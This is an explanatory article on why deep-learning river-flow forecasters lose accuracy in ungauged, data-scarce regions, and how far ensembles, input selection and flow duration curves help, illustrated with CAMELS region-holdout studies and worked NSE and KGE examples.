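# Why deep-learning forecasters fail in regions with little data, and how far ensembles, resampling and input selection help

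## How a forecaster can fail outside its training data, and how the failure is measured

Deep-learning forecasters are neural networks, which are functions with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers. Scientists fit them to past records and then use them to predict quantities such as river flow, rainfall and temperature. The fitting takes a lot of records, but some large areas, called data-scarce regions, have few or no measurements of the quantity people want to forecast. Feng, Lawson and Shen (2020) point out in *Prediction in ungauged regions with sparse flow duration curves* that there are very few river gauges in large areas of Asia, Africa, Oceania, and South and Central America, and in part of the southwestern United States.

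The usual way to forecast in a region without measurements is to use a network trained where measurements are plentiful. This sometimes works well, but sometimes accuracy drops sharply and nobody notices, because there are no local measurements to check the forecasts against. Researchers have tried averaging several models, changing the inputs, and showing the network rare kinds of places more often during training. Whether any of these helps depends on why the forecasts failed.

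### One network for many rivers

River flow is a good running example because its inputs are few and easy to name. A basin is the land that drains to one point on a river. Hydrologists call it gauged if someone measures the flow at that point and ungauged otherwise.

A learned model of river flow takes daily weather series, which hydrologists call forcings, and fixed descriptions of the river basin, called basin attributes. *EvoBench* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for environmental models, supplies five forcings for the preceding 180 days: precipitation, air temperature, incoming solar radiation, incoming heat radiation, and the amount of water that would evaporate if the supply were unlimited. Its 18 basin attributes include average rainfall, the share of precipitation that falls as snow, area, slope, the sand and clay content of the soil, and forest cover. The model predicts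 the day's flow, divided by the basin's area so that large and small rivers share one scale.

The standard network for this job is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. It reads the weather one day at a time and carries a memory forward, which is simply a list of numbers (128 of them in the model of Qu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Utilizing Earth Foundation Models to Enhance the Simulation Performance of Hydrological Models*). From each day's inputs and its own previous output, the network computes three sets of multipliers between 0 and 1, known as gates, and applies them like this:

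new memory = forget gate × old memory + input gate × new values

output = output gate × tanh(new memory)

(The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1.) A last layer turns the output into a flow. A number in the memory that rises on cold, wet days and falls on warm ones would represent a snowpack, even though the equations have no term for snow.

Hydrologists usually train one network on all their basins, with a single set of parameters. They attach each basin's attributes to every day's weather, so the network can predict different flows from the same storm in a steep clay basin and a flat sandy one. Training adjusts the parameters until the squared errors across all the basins are small. To forecast an ungauged basin, the user feeds in that basin's weather and attributes. The network needs no flow measurements from that basin, which makes the method useful but also risky.

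### Input shift and relationship shift

A new region can be out-of-distribution, meaning different from the training data, in two ways. Here, x stands for the inputs and y for the flow.

Under input shift, the new region has values of x, or combinations of values, that are rare or absent in training. *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) defines this formally as covariate shift, in which the distribution p(x) changes while p(y|x), the dependence of outcome on inputs, stays the same. Suppose the driest training basin gets 400 mm of rain a year and the new one gets 150 mm. The same physics governs both, but in a wet basin much of any extra rain reaches the river, while in a very dry one it soaks into the soil and evaporates. The network had no training examples this dry, so the relation it learned between rainfall and river flow could have almost any shape there, and it may well predict flow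 in a dry riverbed.

Under relationship shift, the same inputs lead to different outcomes, usually because something that matters is missing from the list of inputs. Groundwater is the classic case. A basin's water balance, in the form that Xia (2026), in *From hydrological laws to catchment models*, gives it, is

change in storage = precipitation − evaporation − river flow + net inflow across the boundary

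where the last term includes groundwater that crosses from one basin to the next beneath the surface. Over many years the change in storage is close to zero. Take two basins with identical listed attributes, each with 1,000 mm of rain a year and 600 mm of evaporation. The first sits on tight rock, and its river carries the remaining 400 mm. The second sits on porous rock, loses 150 mm underground to a neighbour, and its river carries 250 mm. A network that receives the same inputs for both must return the same answer for both. If its training basins were all of the watertight kind, that answer will be about 400 mm, which is 60% too high for the second river.

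In an ungauged region, the inputs x are available but the outcomes y are not, so only input shift can be detected. Anyone can check whether 150 mm of rain lies outside the training range, but detecting a change in the relationship between x and y requires comparing predictions with outcomes. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives an example in which the inputs keep the same distribution and only their link to the outcome changes; a method that watches for shifts in how a model uses its inputs does not detect the change. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) states that adapting to such a change is impossible without outcome data from the new region.

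Whether a failure counts as one kind or the other depends on what people have measured. If hydrologists could map underground leakage and add it to the attributes, the porous basin's inputs would look unusual. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) makes the related point that when a model lacks an important predictor, a distant region can look familiar in the available inputs even though different relationships apply there. A check on the inputs can therefore warn that a forecaster may fail in a region, but passing the check doesn't show that the forecaster will work there.

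### Two accuracy scores

The Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, or NSE, compares a model's squared errors with those of a very lazy forecaster who predicts the observed average every day. With pₜ for the predicted flow on day t, oₜ for the observed flow and ō for the observed average,

NSE = 1 − Σ(pₜ − oₜ)² / Σ(oₜ − ō)²

A perfect forecast has a Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) of 1, a forecast that always predicts the observed average scores 0, and there is no lower limit. Suppose the observed flows on four days are 1, 2, 6 and 3. Their average is 3, and their squared distances from it are 4, 1, 9 and 0, which add up to 14. Predictions of 2, 2, 4 and 2 have squared errors of 1, 0, 4 and 1, which add up to 6, so NSE = 1 − 6/14 = 0.57. Predictions of 4, 4, 9 and 6 roughly follow the rise and fall of the observed flows but are too high every day. Their squared errors add up to 31, so NSE = 1 − 31/14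 = −1.21.

The Kling–Gupta efficiency, or KGE, takes the forecast apart into three qualities and measures how far each is from ideal:

KGE = 1 − √[(ρ − 1)² + (α − 1)² + (β − 1)²]

Here ρ is the correlation between predicted and observed flows, α is the predicted standard deviation divided by the observed one, and β is the predicted average divided by the observed one. A perfect score is again 1. The two scores can behave differently, as the example shows.

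| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | NSE | KGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed flow | 1 | 2 | 6 | 3 | | |
| Close, but too flat | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Right shape, too high | 4 | 4 | 9 | 6 | −1.21 | 0.08 |
| Observed average every day | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | −0.41 |

The forecast that is too high has nearly perfect correlation (0.98) and about the right variability (α = 1.09), so its error comes from its bias (β = 1.92). It scores far worse than the lazy forecast on NSE but better on KGE. Knoben, Freer and Woods (2019) warn in *Inherent benchmark or not?* against interpreting KGE values as if they were NSE values. A constant forecast at the observed average scores 0 on NSE but 1 − √2, or about −0.41, on KGE, so a forecast with a KGE slightly below zero can still beat it.

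Both scores can miss errors. NSE squares the errors, so high flows dominate it. In the example, day 3 alone supplies 9 of the 14 units in the denominator. In a dry basin with a handful of floods in a decade, the score may depend mostly on those few days and barely reflect how the model performs on the rest. The β term in KGE compares only averages, so it can miss errors that offset each other. Sun and colleagues found errors of this kind in dry basins, where their LSTM predicted low flows much too high and peaks too low.

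Studies then usually report the median score over all test basins, which doesn't show how low the scores fall in the worse half. Those lower scores matter most to someone who wants to rule out disastrous forecasts in an ungauged region.

### Three tests of rising difficulty

No one can compute either score for a river without a gauge, so hydrologists withhold some records of gauged basins from training and test the model on them. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Ensembling differentiable process-based and data-driven models with diverse meteorological forcing datasets*, run the three usual versions of this test on CAMELS, a public dataset of 671 United States basins.

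In the easiest test, the network trains on every basin and then predicts a period it did not train on. A random-holdout test, which hydrologists call PUB (prediction in ungauged basins), removes randomly chosen basins from training, but most of them still have neighbours in the training set. A region-holdout test, or PUR (prediction in ungauged regions), removes a whole contiguous region, so the neighbours are missing too. Feng and colleagues, for instance, divided the contiguous United States into seven such regions and withheld each in turn.

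| Test | What training lacks | Median NSE, best ensemble of Li and colleagues | Median NSE, LSTM of Qu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| New years | the test years | 0.83 | 0.706 |
| Random holdout | the test basins | 0.79 | 0.553 |
| Region or type holdout | the test basins and those most like them | 0.70 | 0.374 or 0.355 |

The columns don't give a fair comparison of the models, because Li and colleagues average many models while Qu and colleagues deliberately keep theirs simple. The last row also mixes two designs. Li and colleagues withhold regions on a map, while Qu and colleagues sort the basins into ten types and withhold one type at a time. They have two figures because they sort the basins either by listed attributes or by satellite imagery. Withholding a type deliberately creates input shift, which withholding a region may not do. Still, the scores fall in the same order in both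 columns, and when Sun and colleagues also withheld whole types, their LSTM's score fell from 0.674 at known basins to 0.484.

An experiment by Qu and colleagues suggests why the first test is so easy. They replaced each basin's attributes with 64 random numbers. The network did about as well as before at known basins, but its median NSE at withheld basins was 0.137. The random numbers contain no information about slope or soil, but they identify each basin, so the network can learn that one basin responds slowly to rain and another floods at once. Real attributes can also identify basins, so a high score at known basins is weak evidence that a network has learned how slope or soil affects a river.

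The random holdout keeps the test basins out of training but leaves their neighbours in. Feng and colleagues explain that neural networks tend to make similar predictions for inputs that lie close together, so where gauges are dense, a network can score well by interpolating between nearby basins even if it has the underlying relationships wrong. Neighbouring basins usually have similar weather and rock. If a test basin and its neighbour both leak groundwater, the network has already learned from the neighbour how much flow to expect.

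Nearby locations can also share errors in the data. *Fusing Earth observation embeddings and spaceborne terrain with meteorological forcing*, a 2026 paper on flood depth, reports an average elevation error of 0.530 m when test points are chosen at random, and between 0.775 and 0.982 m when whole sub-regions are left out of training. A plausible reason is that the satellite elevation map has similar errors at nearby points. The model can learn to correct these errors from neighbouring flood marks, but the correction does not work elsewhere.

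The choice of test can change which model looks best. In *Spatial Dependence in the Self-Response* (2026), a plain regression performed almost as well when tested on whole regions as on random points, while models that use information from neighbouring places did about one percentage point worse on whole regions. Among those spatial models, the one that fit the training data best by a standard criterion performed worst in the withheld regions.

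A region holdout can also overstate a model's error. Linnenbrink and colleagues review a long dispute in ecology, where maps of nematode abundance, for example, explain 46% of the variation under a random test and 19% under a spatial one. One camp considers the lower figure more accurate. The other, following a 2021 paper by Wadoux and colleagues, objects that if the measurements are spread evenly over the area to be mapped, most predictions will have a measurement nearby, and a test that removes all the neighbours makes the map look worse than it is. Simulations support both positions, but in different settings. Linnenbrink and colleagues conclude that the distances between test points and training points should match the distances over which the model will have to predict in use.

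That seems right, and it is a reason to prefer the region holdout for data-scarce regions. Even the region holdout may overstate how well a model would do on another continent. A withheld part of the United States still shares its weather datasets and gauging practice with the rest of the country, but on another continent these may differ too.

### Why more inputs can hurt

Imagine training the same kind of network many times, each time on a different sample of basins, and asking every version for the flow at one new place. The answers will scatter. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, use the traditional picture of a dartboard: bias is the distance from the bullseye to the centre of the cluster of darts, and variance is the width of the cluster. For squared error, a decomposition published by Geman and colleagues in 1992 makes this exact:

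expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the part of the error that no model could predict from the inputs. Reducing either of the other two parts, bias and variance, tends to increase the other. A rigid model with few inputs makes much the same predictions whatever sample it was trained on, but they may be consistently wrong. A flexible model with many inputs can be close to the truth on average, though any single version depends heavily on which basins were in its training sample. Li and colleagues describe the LSTM as a flexible model of this kind.

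Extra attributes can do harm because the training basins cover too few of the possible combinations. Ten years of daily data from 1,000 basins make about 3.65 million training days, but a basin's attributes never change, so there are only 1,000 examples for learning what attributes do. Splitting each of 18 attributes into just high and low gives 262,144 possible combinations, nearly all of which will be empty. Five attributes give 32. (Real attributes are correlated, so the true contrast is smaller, but it doesn't go away.) Where combinations are missing, many different rules fit the training basins equally well but give different predictions for a new one. If clay soil and steep slopes occurred together, for example, one sample of basins may suggest that clay makes floods sharper, and another that steep slopes do. The two rules then give different predictions in a region with steep slopes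 and sandy soil. Feng and colleagues also conclude from their withheld regions that, with limited data, more attributes raise the variance and the risk of overfitting, which means fitting accidents of the training sample. But leaving attributes out introduces bias, because a model without soil data must treat sand and clay alike.

### What averaging can remove

An ensemble averages the predictions of M models, called its members. Member i has error b + eᵢ, where b is a bias that all members share and eᵢ is the member's own deviation, with mean zero and variance s². Any two members' deviations have correlation r.

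The error of the averaged forecast is b plus the average of the eᵢ. To find the variance of that average, add up every pairing of deviations and divide by M². There are M pairings of a deviation with itself, each worth s², and M(M − 1) pairings of two different members, each worth rs². The sum simplifies, and

expected squared error of the average = b² + s²(r + (1 − r)/M)

For an ensemble of 18 members with s² = 4 and r = 0.5, the second term is 4 × (0.5 + 0.5/18) = 2.11, compared with 4 for a single member. If the shared bias is 1, averaging cuts the expected squared error from 5 to 3.11, a fall of 38%. If the shared bias is 3, the error falls from 13 to 11.11, or only 15%. The reduction is 1.89 in both cases because averaging reduces only the error that the members don't share.

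More members would hardly help. With infinitely many, the first of those ensembles would still have an error of 3, because the term rs² doesn't shrink as M grows. Lowering the correlation would help much more. Six members with r = 0.2 would have an error of 2.33. The textbook chapter *Random Forests* describes a well-known way to lower the correlation. A random forest averages many decision trees, and each branching point in a tree can use only a small random subset of the inputs, which makes the trees less alike. This restriction does harm when only a few of the inputs matter, because a small subset will often contain none of them.

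A second result, due to Krogh and Vedelsby and set out by Wood and colleagues, holds for every prediction without assumptions about bias or correlation. The squared error of the ensemble's average prediction equals the members' average squared error minus the average squared distance of their predictions from that average. The ensemble's squared error therefore can't exceed its members' average, though it can exceed that of the best member. For example, if two members predict flows of 2 and 4, their average is 3 and each lies 1 away from it. The ensemble is exactly right if the true flow is 3 but has a squared error of 9 if the true flow is 6, even though the members disagree by the same amount in both cases.

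Errors from relationship shift are hard to reduce by averaging. Eighteen LSTMs trained on watertight basins may differ by a few millimetres a year, but in the porous basin all of them will be about 150 mm too high. In the general form of the ensemble formula, which *DICE* (2021) credits to Ueda and Nakano, b is the average of the members' biases, so it shrinks only if some members err in the other direction. If one model runs 150 mm too high and another runs 50 mm too low, their average is 50 mm too high. Retraining the same network with new random numbers is unlikely to produce a model that runs too low, because every copy learns from the same watertight basins.

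## Withholding whole regions of the United States: the input-selection ensemble

If a network retrained with new random numbers mostly repeats its mistakes, averaging the retrained copies will cancel few errors. Giving the networks different inputs is an easy way to make them differ more. Feng and colleagues tried this in 2020 on whole regions of the United States that they had left out of training. Their input-selection ensemble averages the predictions of networks given all the available basin attributes, networks given five, and networks given none.

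The 2020 preprint tests the ensemble together with flow duration curves, which summarise how often a river reaches each level of flow. The version that Feng, Lawson and Shen published in *Geophysical Research Letters* in 2021, *Mitigating Prediction Error of Deep Learning Streamflow Models in Large Data‐Sparse Regions*, also tests a satellite product for soil moisture. Later models have scored higher: the preprint's best median NSE for withheld regions was 0.614, compared with 0.70 for the best ensemble of Li and colleagues. The older study is still worth examining in detail because it introduced the remedy and describes which inputs failed in which regions.

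### Seven regions and three sets of inputs

Feng and colleagues drew their seven regions by merging neighbouring areas on the official map of major drainage areas, so that each region held a similar number of the 671 CAMELS basins, a little under 100 on average. The average region covers 1.26 million km², about the size of South Africa. They didn't try to match the borders to landforms or vegetation zones, because the gaps in real gauge networks often don't follow those boundaries.

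For each region in turn, they trained networks on the basins of the other six, using daily data from October 1985 to September 1995. They then tested the networks on the withheld basins from October 1995 to September 2005, so both the basins and the period were new. The networks received no past flow measurements as inputs, since ungauged rivers have none.

The largest set of inputs had 26 attributes. Seventeen describe topography, land cover, soil and geology, and nine are long-term climate averages. A smaller set kept only slope, area, forest fraction, soil porosity and the maximum amount of water the soil can hold. The remaining networks had no attributes. They still received the daily weather, so they could respond to a cold winter or a long drought, but they had to predict the same flow for any two basins with the same weather. In networks trained on all 671 basins and tested on new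 years, removing the attributes lowered the median NSE from 0.74 to 0.58.

They trained six networks on each set of inputs, changing only the random numbers, and averaged the six predictions to form a seed ensemble. The input-selection ensemble averages all 18 predictions from the three sets. Withholding each of the seven regions in turn required 126 trained networks, not counting any that used flow duration curves. Every score for a single set of inputs comes from a seed ensemble, so where a set of inputs failed, averaging over seeds had not prevented it.

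To check whether the networks were poor, the authors also ran a random-holdout test with the same design as a well-known 2019 benchmark by Kratzert and colleagues. They divided 531 of the basins at random into 12 groups and withheld one group at a time. Their median scores were essentially the same as the benchmark's, so a badly built network is unlikely to explain the results when whole regions were withheld.

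### The Southwest and the Northwest

The all-attribute networks did worse in every region when that region was withheld from training. Their median NSE was 0.10 to 0.60 lower across regions than that of a network trained on all 671 basins, and 0.22 lower on average.

The Southwest was by far the worst case. The median NSE there was 0.74 when the region's basins were in the training set. When they were not, Feng and colleagues tried four versions of the all-attribute model, apparently including three that also received flow duration curves, and the best reached 0.17. A typical basin's squared error rose from 26% to at least 83% of the error from always predicting the basin's mean flow. The largest drop, 0.60, almost certainly occurred in this region. If so, the other six regions lost about 0.16 on average, which is serious but leaves a usable forecast in many basins.

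Away from the coast, the Southwest is arid, and groundwater dominates the flow of its rivers. Feng and colleagues presume that geology matters a great deal there and that the networks had learned its effects wrongly from the other six regions. The five-attribute and no-attribute networks give this some support, because both did better in the Southwest than the all-attribute networks despite having no information about geology. If the only problem had been that southwestern rivers behave differently, removing attributes shouldn't have helped much, so at least part of the failure must have come from what the networks had learned about the attributes. The score of 0.74 at known basins doesn't count against this, since there the networks can simply use the attributes to identify each basin.

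Using fewer inputs is not always safer. In the Northwest, the five-attribute networks' scores varied widely from basin to basin, and their median NSE fell below 0.3. The region includes part of the Rocky Mountains, and its precipitation varies greatly over short distances, which might make it hard to forecast. But *The suitability of differentiable, physics-informed machine learning hydrologic models for ungauged regions* (Feng, Beck and colleagues, 2023) reports a later repeat of the seven-region test with 35 attributes, in which the Northwest was one of the two regions where all the models did best, with median scores close to 0.6 or higher. The repeat used other weather data and tested the models on the same years they were trained on, which makes the task somewhat easier, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the low scores came from the choice of five attributes rather than from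 the region.

It is less clear why those five attributes did so badly. Feng and colleagues think the networks may have overfitted some of them, even with so few. The networks may also have lacked information they needed, because the five leave out every climate average and all the geology. Which explanation is right can't be told from the scores, and it matters because the remedy for overfitting is to use fewer attributes, while the remedy for missing information is to add more.

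In most of the other regions the no-attribute networks were the weakest. The order of the other two sets varied.

Before seeing results from the Southwest, a modeller would have had little reason to leave out the attributes. The usual way to choose inputs is to compare scores on the available data, and those scores strongly favoured the attributes. The all-attribute networks did well both at known basins and at randomly withheld ones. A modeller could also have withheld whole regions from among those with gauges, but without the Southwest, the no-attribute networks would have come last in most of the remaining regions. In the Southwest, they did better than the all-attribute networks. A check on the inputs might have flagged such a dry region, but it would not have shown that the attributes should be dropped, and dropping them would probably have been a mistake in the Northwest.

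In the 2023 study, Feng and colleagues offer a tentative explanation for why these two regions were so hard to predict. They suspect that the Southwest, the Northwest and one other region have unusually diverse landscapes, while several of the rest are fairly uniform forest or prairie. Removing a diverse region takes more kinds of basin out of the training data. They say it is unclear why the differences between models were largest in these regions.

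### What averaging gained

If nobody can tell which inputs will fail, a modeller can average the predictions of networks trained on different sets of inputs, since they may not all fail together. Feng and colleagues argue that each set makes the network form a different internal representation, meaning the numbers it computes between input and prediction. Suppose the training basins with the most limestone also happen to be the rainiest. An all-attribute network may learn that limestone raises river flow. A five-attribute network has no input for limestone, so it can't make this mistake, though it may make a similar one with forest or slope. In a region with dry limestone hills, the two networks are likely to be wrong in different ways, and averaging their predictions removes some of the error.

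The results in five of the seven regions fit this account, because there the ensemble scored higher than the best single set of inputs. Its average gain over the all-attribute networks was 0.032, which recovers about one seventh of the average loss of 0.22 from withholding a region. The paper does not specify whether the 0.032 is an average over all seven regions or only these five. This matters because the all-attribute networks had so much room for improvement in the Southwest.

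In the Southwest and the Northwest, the ensemble evidently had no clear advantage over its best set of inputs, since the authors claim an improvement over the best member only in five other regions. Using that set alone would have worked about as well, or better, for anyone who knew in advance which set it was.

Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose the true flow is 10, and compare two cases.

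| Predictions from the three sets | Their average | Squared error of the average | Squared error of the best set | Mean squared error of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 9 and 8 | 9.67 | 0.11 | 1 | 3 |
| 16, 11 and 9 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 12.67 |

When the predictions are 12, 9 and 8, the errors are similar in size but differ in direction, so the average is more accurate than any single prediction. When they are 16, 11 and 9, one prediction is far off and pulls the average away from the truth. The average is then less accurate than the best prediction, but still much more accurate than the worst, and more accurate than a modeller could expect from picking one of the three at random.

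This protection against the worst member holds for any set of models. By Krogh and Vedelsby's result, the ensemble's NSE in every basin is at least as high as the average NSE of its members. The authors report that the ensemble had none of the aberrantly bad results that single sets of inputs sometimes produced, and they call this more important than the average gain. Some of this improvement was bound to happen, because an average of 18 networks will nearly always look less erratic than the individual networks. Krogh and Vedelsby's result does not guarantee that the ensemble will beat its best member, so the five regions where it did are better evidence that different inputs led to different errors.

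The result also doesn't guarantee a minimum score for the ensemble. If the forecasts from two sets of inputs are badly wrong in the same direction, their average will be too. Part of the evidence that this didn't happen is that the ensemble's lower whiskers in box plots tended to end higher than those of the single sets. Whiskers are a rough guide to the very worst forecasts, because they conventionally leave out the most extreme basins. The abstract of *Mitigating Prediction Error* also reports "greatly reduced catastrophic failures", not their elimination.

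Some of the 0.032 gain may come simply from averaging more networks, since the ensemble uses 18 and the all-attribute score comes from six. That part is probably small, because extra networks with the same inputs share most of their errors. Li and colleagues found only slight improvements when they went from three seeds to ten, though they were predicting new years at known basins. Training 18 all-attribute networks would have shown how much the extra networks contribute, but Feng and colleagues trained only six for each set of inputs.

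A related experiment on stream temperature found a similar pattern. Rahmani, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning approaches for improving prediction of daily stream temperature*, trained LSTMs on up to 415 United States basins and tested them on 40 withheld at random. They used four sets of attributes. Each smaller set dropped attributes that seemed redundant or less important, and the smallest kept only a few, such as drainage area, slope, land cover and reservoir storage. They trained six networks on each set, for an ensemble of 24.

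Averaging over the four sets gave slightly better results than using the full set. The median NSE was similar for both, but the ensemble's lower whisker was shorter, so very poor results were less common. Rahmani and colleagues say in their abstract that the ensemble "moderately mitigated attribute overfitting", which seems about right. The test was easier than withholding regions, and the networks also received measured river flow as an input. The two studies share some authors, including Shen and Lawson, but they predict different quantities and use different datasets. In both, averaging did little for the typical basin and more for those with poor predictions.

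### Flow duration curves

Averaging relies on what the networks learned in other regions. Feng and colleagues also tried adding "soft data" about the rivers in the withheld region. Soft data are less detailed than a daily flow record but easier to find. The researchers' example is the flow duration curve, which gives the flow that a river equals or exceeds for each percentage of the time.

A flow duration curve ranks daily flows from highest to lowest. Flows of 1, 2, 6 and 3 on four successive days become 6, 3, 2 and 1. The curve shows that the river reached 6 on a quarter of the days, at least 3 on half of them, at least 2 on three quarters and at least 1 on all of them. The same four flows in any other order would give the same curve, so it doesn't show when a flood came or which storm produced it, and nobody could train a daily forecaster on such curves alone.

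The curves are also easier to obtain because they leave out the dates. Engineering handbooks have long printed them, and hydrologists have built regional curves for many places with few gauges by combining several basins. Some countries, such as China and Ethiopia, record daily flows but don't make them openly available. Elsewhere, flow records exist from before the 1990s, but there is no good weather data for the same years. Such records are of little use for training an LSTM, which needs weather and flow for the same days, but they are enough to draw a curve. Satellites may also help. The authors mention SWOT, a mission then about to launch, which would pass over large rivers about every 21 days. That is too infrequent to follow a flood, but several years of passes would show roughly how often each flow occurs.

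In the experiment, the curve for each basin consisted of 100 numbers, one for each percentile. A small convolutional network, which the authors call an encoder, turned them into features for the LSTM. A convolutional network slides a short list of weights, called a filter, along its input and computes a weighted sum at each position. With three weights, the result at position k of a curve c would be

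feature at k = g(w₁cₖ + w₂cₖ₊₁ + w₃cₖ₊₂ + b)

where g is a simple fixed function and training sets the weights w and the constant b. If the weights were 1, 0 and −1, for example, the sum would measure how steeply the curve drops at that point. A river with sharp floods and little flow in between has a steep curve, and one that groundwater feeds steadily has a flat one. The encoder's output is a set of fixed numbers for each basin, which the LSTM receives every day together with the weather and any attributes. Nobody specifies what these numbers should measure. The encoder and the LSTM train together, and the weights settle on whatever improves the flow predictions.

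At known basins, the curves raised the median NSE of the no-attribute network from 0.58 to 0.66 but added essentially nothing when the network already had attributes. In the random-holdout test, they again clearly improved the no-attribute network and only marginally improved the network with all attributes.

The curves helped in withheld regions even when attributes were available. In one experiment, every test basin had its own curve. In two others, only a third or a tenth of the basins had one, and the rest used the curve of the nearest basin that did. These are the median scores of the input-selection ensemble over all seven regions.

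| Test basins with their own flow duration curve | Median NSE | Median KGE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.568 | 0.556 |
| One in ten | 0.597 | 0.585 |
| One in three | 0.605 | 0.601 |
| All | 0.614 | 0.619 |

Using curves for a tenth of the basins gave nearly two thirds of the gain in NSE that came from using curves for all of them. At that density, a region the size of South Africa has about ten curves, so a borrowed curve could come from quite far away. The gain was obvious at this density in four of the seven regions, including the Southwest and the Northwest. In one region in the middle of the country, the curves made little difference at any density.

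The flow duration curve is redundant at known basins but useful in new ones. The authors argue that a network trained on a basin's daily flows can learn from them roughly what the curve would have provided. In a new region it has no daily flows to learn from, so the curve supplies the missing information. They add that the link between a flow duration curve and the flow itself is much the same everywhere, while the effect of an attribute such as soil type depends on the basin's other characteristics. What a network learns from the curve should therefore transfer better to a new region than what it learns from such attributes.

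If this account is right, networks with few or no attributes should gain more from the curves than networks with all of them, and they did. Curves raised the median NSE by an average of 0.079 for the no-attribute networks and 0.083 for the five-attribute ones, but by only 0.033 for those with all attributes. The all-attribute networks could fit the training data well without the curves, so they learned to rely mostly on attributes. They continued to do so in the withheld region, where it hurt their predictions. If the ceiling of 0.17 in the Southwest includes versions with flow duration curves, as it appears to, then the all-attribute networks failed there even when their inputs included a summary of the streamflow they were meant to predict.

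Unlike averaging, flow duration curves add flow measurements from the target region. In the earlier groundwater example, they would distinguish the leaking basin from the watertight one, because the average height of a flow duration curve is the river's average flow. So the curves can address relationship shift, which averaging mostly can't. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that their ensemble "cannot inform us of the unobservable processes in the ungauged basins".

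The drawback is that a region with flow duration curves is not completely ungauged, because someone must have measured some of its rivers. The experiment also used better curves than are likely to be available in practice. Each came from a good gauge and from the ten years just before the test. A handbook curve might rest on a short record from decades ago, before a dam was built or the climate changed, and the preprint does not test how much accuracy would fall with curves like that.

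The authors mapped three of the features that the encoder extracted in a no-attribute network trained on all the basins. One closely resembled a map of the baseflow index, the share of a river's flow that arrives slowly, mainly from groundwater. Another had low values in mountainous and snowy areas. Since groundwater was the presumed cause of trouble in the Southwest, it would make sense for a feature resembling the baseflow index to help there. In the published abstract, the authors also credit the flow distributions with improving predictions of low flows, which depend heavily on groundwater. However, the maps were compared only by eye, and the authors advise caution in interpreting what a network has learned from a small dataset.

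Feng and colleagues compare their median KGE of 0.62 with the 0.46 that Beck and colleagues obtained in 2020 for 4,229 small basins around the world, using a conventional hydrologic model whose parameters they estimated from maps. Beck and colleagues withheld basins at random, which should have made their task easier, but their basins were more thinly spread and came from every continent. Feng and colleagues say that the figures are not directly comparable. *Mitigating Prediction Error* nevertheless states in its abstract that deep networks scored better in ungauged regions than traditional hydrologic models. Feng and colleagues wrote in their 2023 study that nobody had yet run systematic region-holdout tests on conventional models, so the claim rested on comparing networks in a hard test with conventional models in easier ones. This favored the conventional models in one way, but it doesn't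 show how much their scores would have fallen in the hard test. If a model has few adjustable parameters, its score might fall less than a network's.

The satellite soil moisture in the published version is another kind of soft data. Satellites can observe the ground in regions with no river gauges, but soil moisture contains less of what a forecaster needs. Wet soil makes rain more likely to run off into a river, but it doesn't indicate how much water then leaks away underground, and two basins with equally wet soil can have very different flows.

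## Choosing the inputs that describe a place

In the Southwest, Feng and colleagues' networks that were given every basin attribute did worse than those given none, so something the networks had learned about attributes elsewhere was misleading there. They may never have learned much about attributes in the first place, because a network can use a list of two dozen attributes simply to identify each basin it trained on. That doesn't help in a new basin, where the attributes are useful only as a description of the basin.

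### Identifying a basin or describing it

Heudorfer, Gupta and Loritz (2025), in *Are Deep Learning Models in Hydrology Entity Aware?*, tried to separate these two uses. They trained LSTMs on 531 of the CAMELS basins and gave every network the same 15 daily weather series: precipitation, sunlight, humidity, and the day's lowest and highest temperature, each from three datasets. One version also received 27 physical attributes, such as slope, forest cover and soil type. Another received the average and standard deviation of each weather series, 30 numbers that describe a basin's climate but contain no direct information about its land. The last received only the weather series.

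They tested each version at known basins in years outside the training period. They then ran a random-holdout test, in which they divided the basins into five groups, trained on four and predicted the fifth, and repeated this until they had predicted every group.

At known basins, the version with 27 attributes matched the standard benchmark for this dataset, a median NSE of 0.797 when the benchmark's networks are scored individually. Kratzert and colleagues, who set the benchmark, reported 0.821 after averaging the predictions of ten networks. At withheld basins, the version with attributes scored about 0.69. The version without them scored about 0.64, roughly the same as at known basins. The physical attributes therefore raised the score by about 0.16 at basins the network had trained on and by about 0.05 at basins it hadn't. The 30 weather statistics also helped more at known basins, but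 scored slightly below the physical attributes in both tests.

Part of the lead would be lost at a new basin even if a network used slope and soil perfectly, because at a known basin it has also trained on years of that river's own flow, which 27 attributes cannot fully replace. But the weather statistics, which contain no information about slope or soil, did nearly as well as the physical attributes. That is harder to explain if the networks were making good use of the land's properties.

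Replacing the attributes with random numbers tests the name-tag explanation more directly. When Qu and colleagues did this, the random numbers worked about as well as real attributes at known basins but failed at withheld ones. Li and others had already found, in a 2022 paper separate from the ensemble study discussed earlier, that random values can replace attributes at known sites.

The same thing happens with groundwater. Heudorfer, Liesch and Broda (2024), in *On the challenges of global entity-aware deep learning models for groundwater level prediction*, trained networks on weekly water levels from 108 wells across Germany. They compared 18 attributes describing the rock, soil, terrain, land cover and climate at each well with random whole numbers between 0 and 9. They also tried nine statistics computed from each well's past levels.

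After publication, they found a coding error that had paired wells with the wrong attributes in the test on withheld wells. The scores below for that test are the corrected ones from their 2025 corrigendum.

| Attributes given to the network | NSE at known wells | NSE at withheld wells |
|---|---|---|
| 18 environmental attributes | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| 18 random numbers | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| 9 random numbers | 0.81 | 0.66 |
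| 9 statistics of the well's past levels | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| None | 0.73 | 0.73 |

At known wells, the networks forecast as well with random numbers as with the real attributes. At withheld wells, they did slightly better with the real attributes than with random numbers, but slightly worse than with no attributes. Correcting the error that had given them the wrong environmental attributes barely changed the score, as one would expect if the networks got little from the attributes' content.

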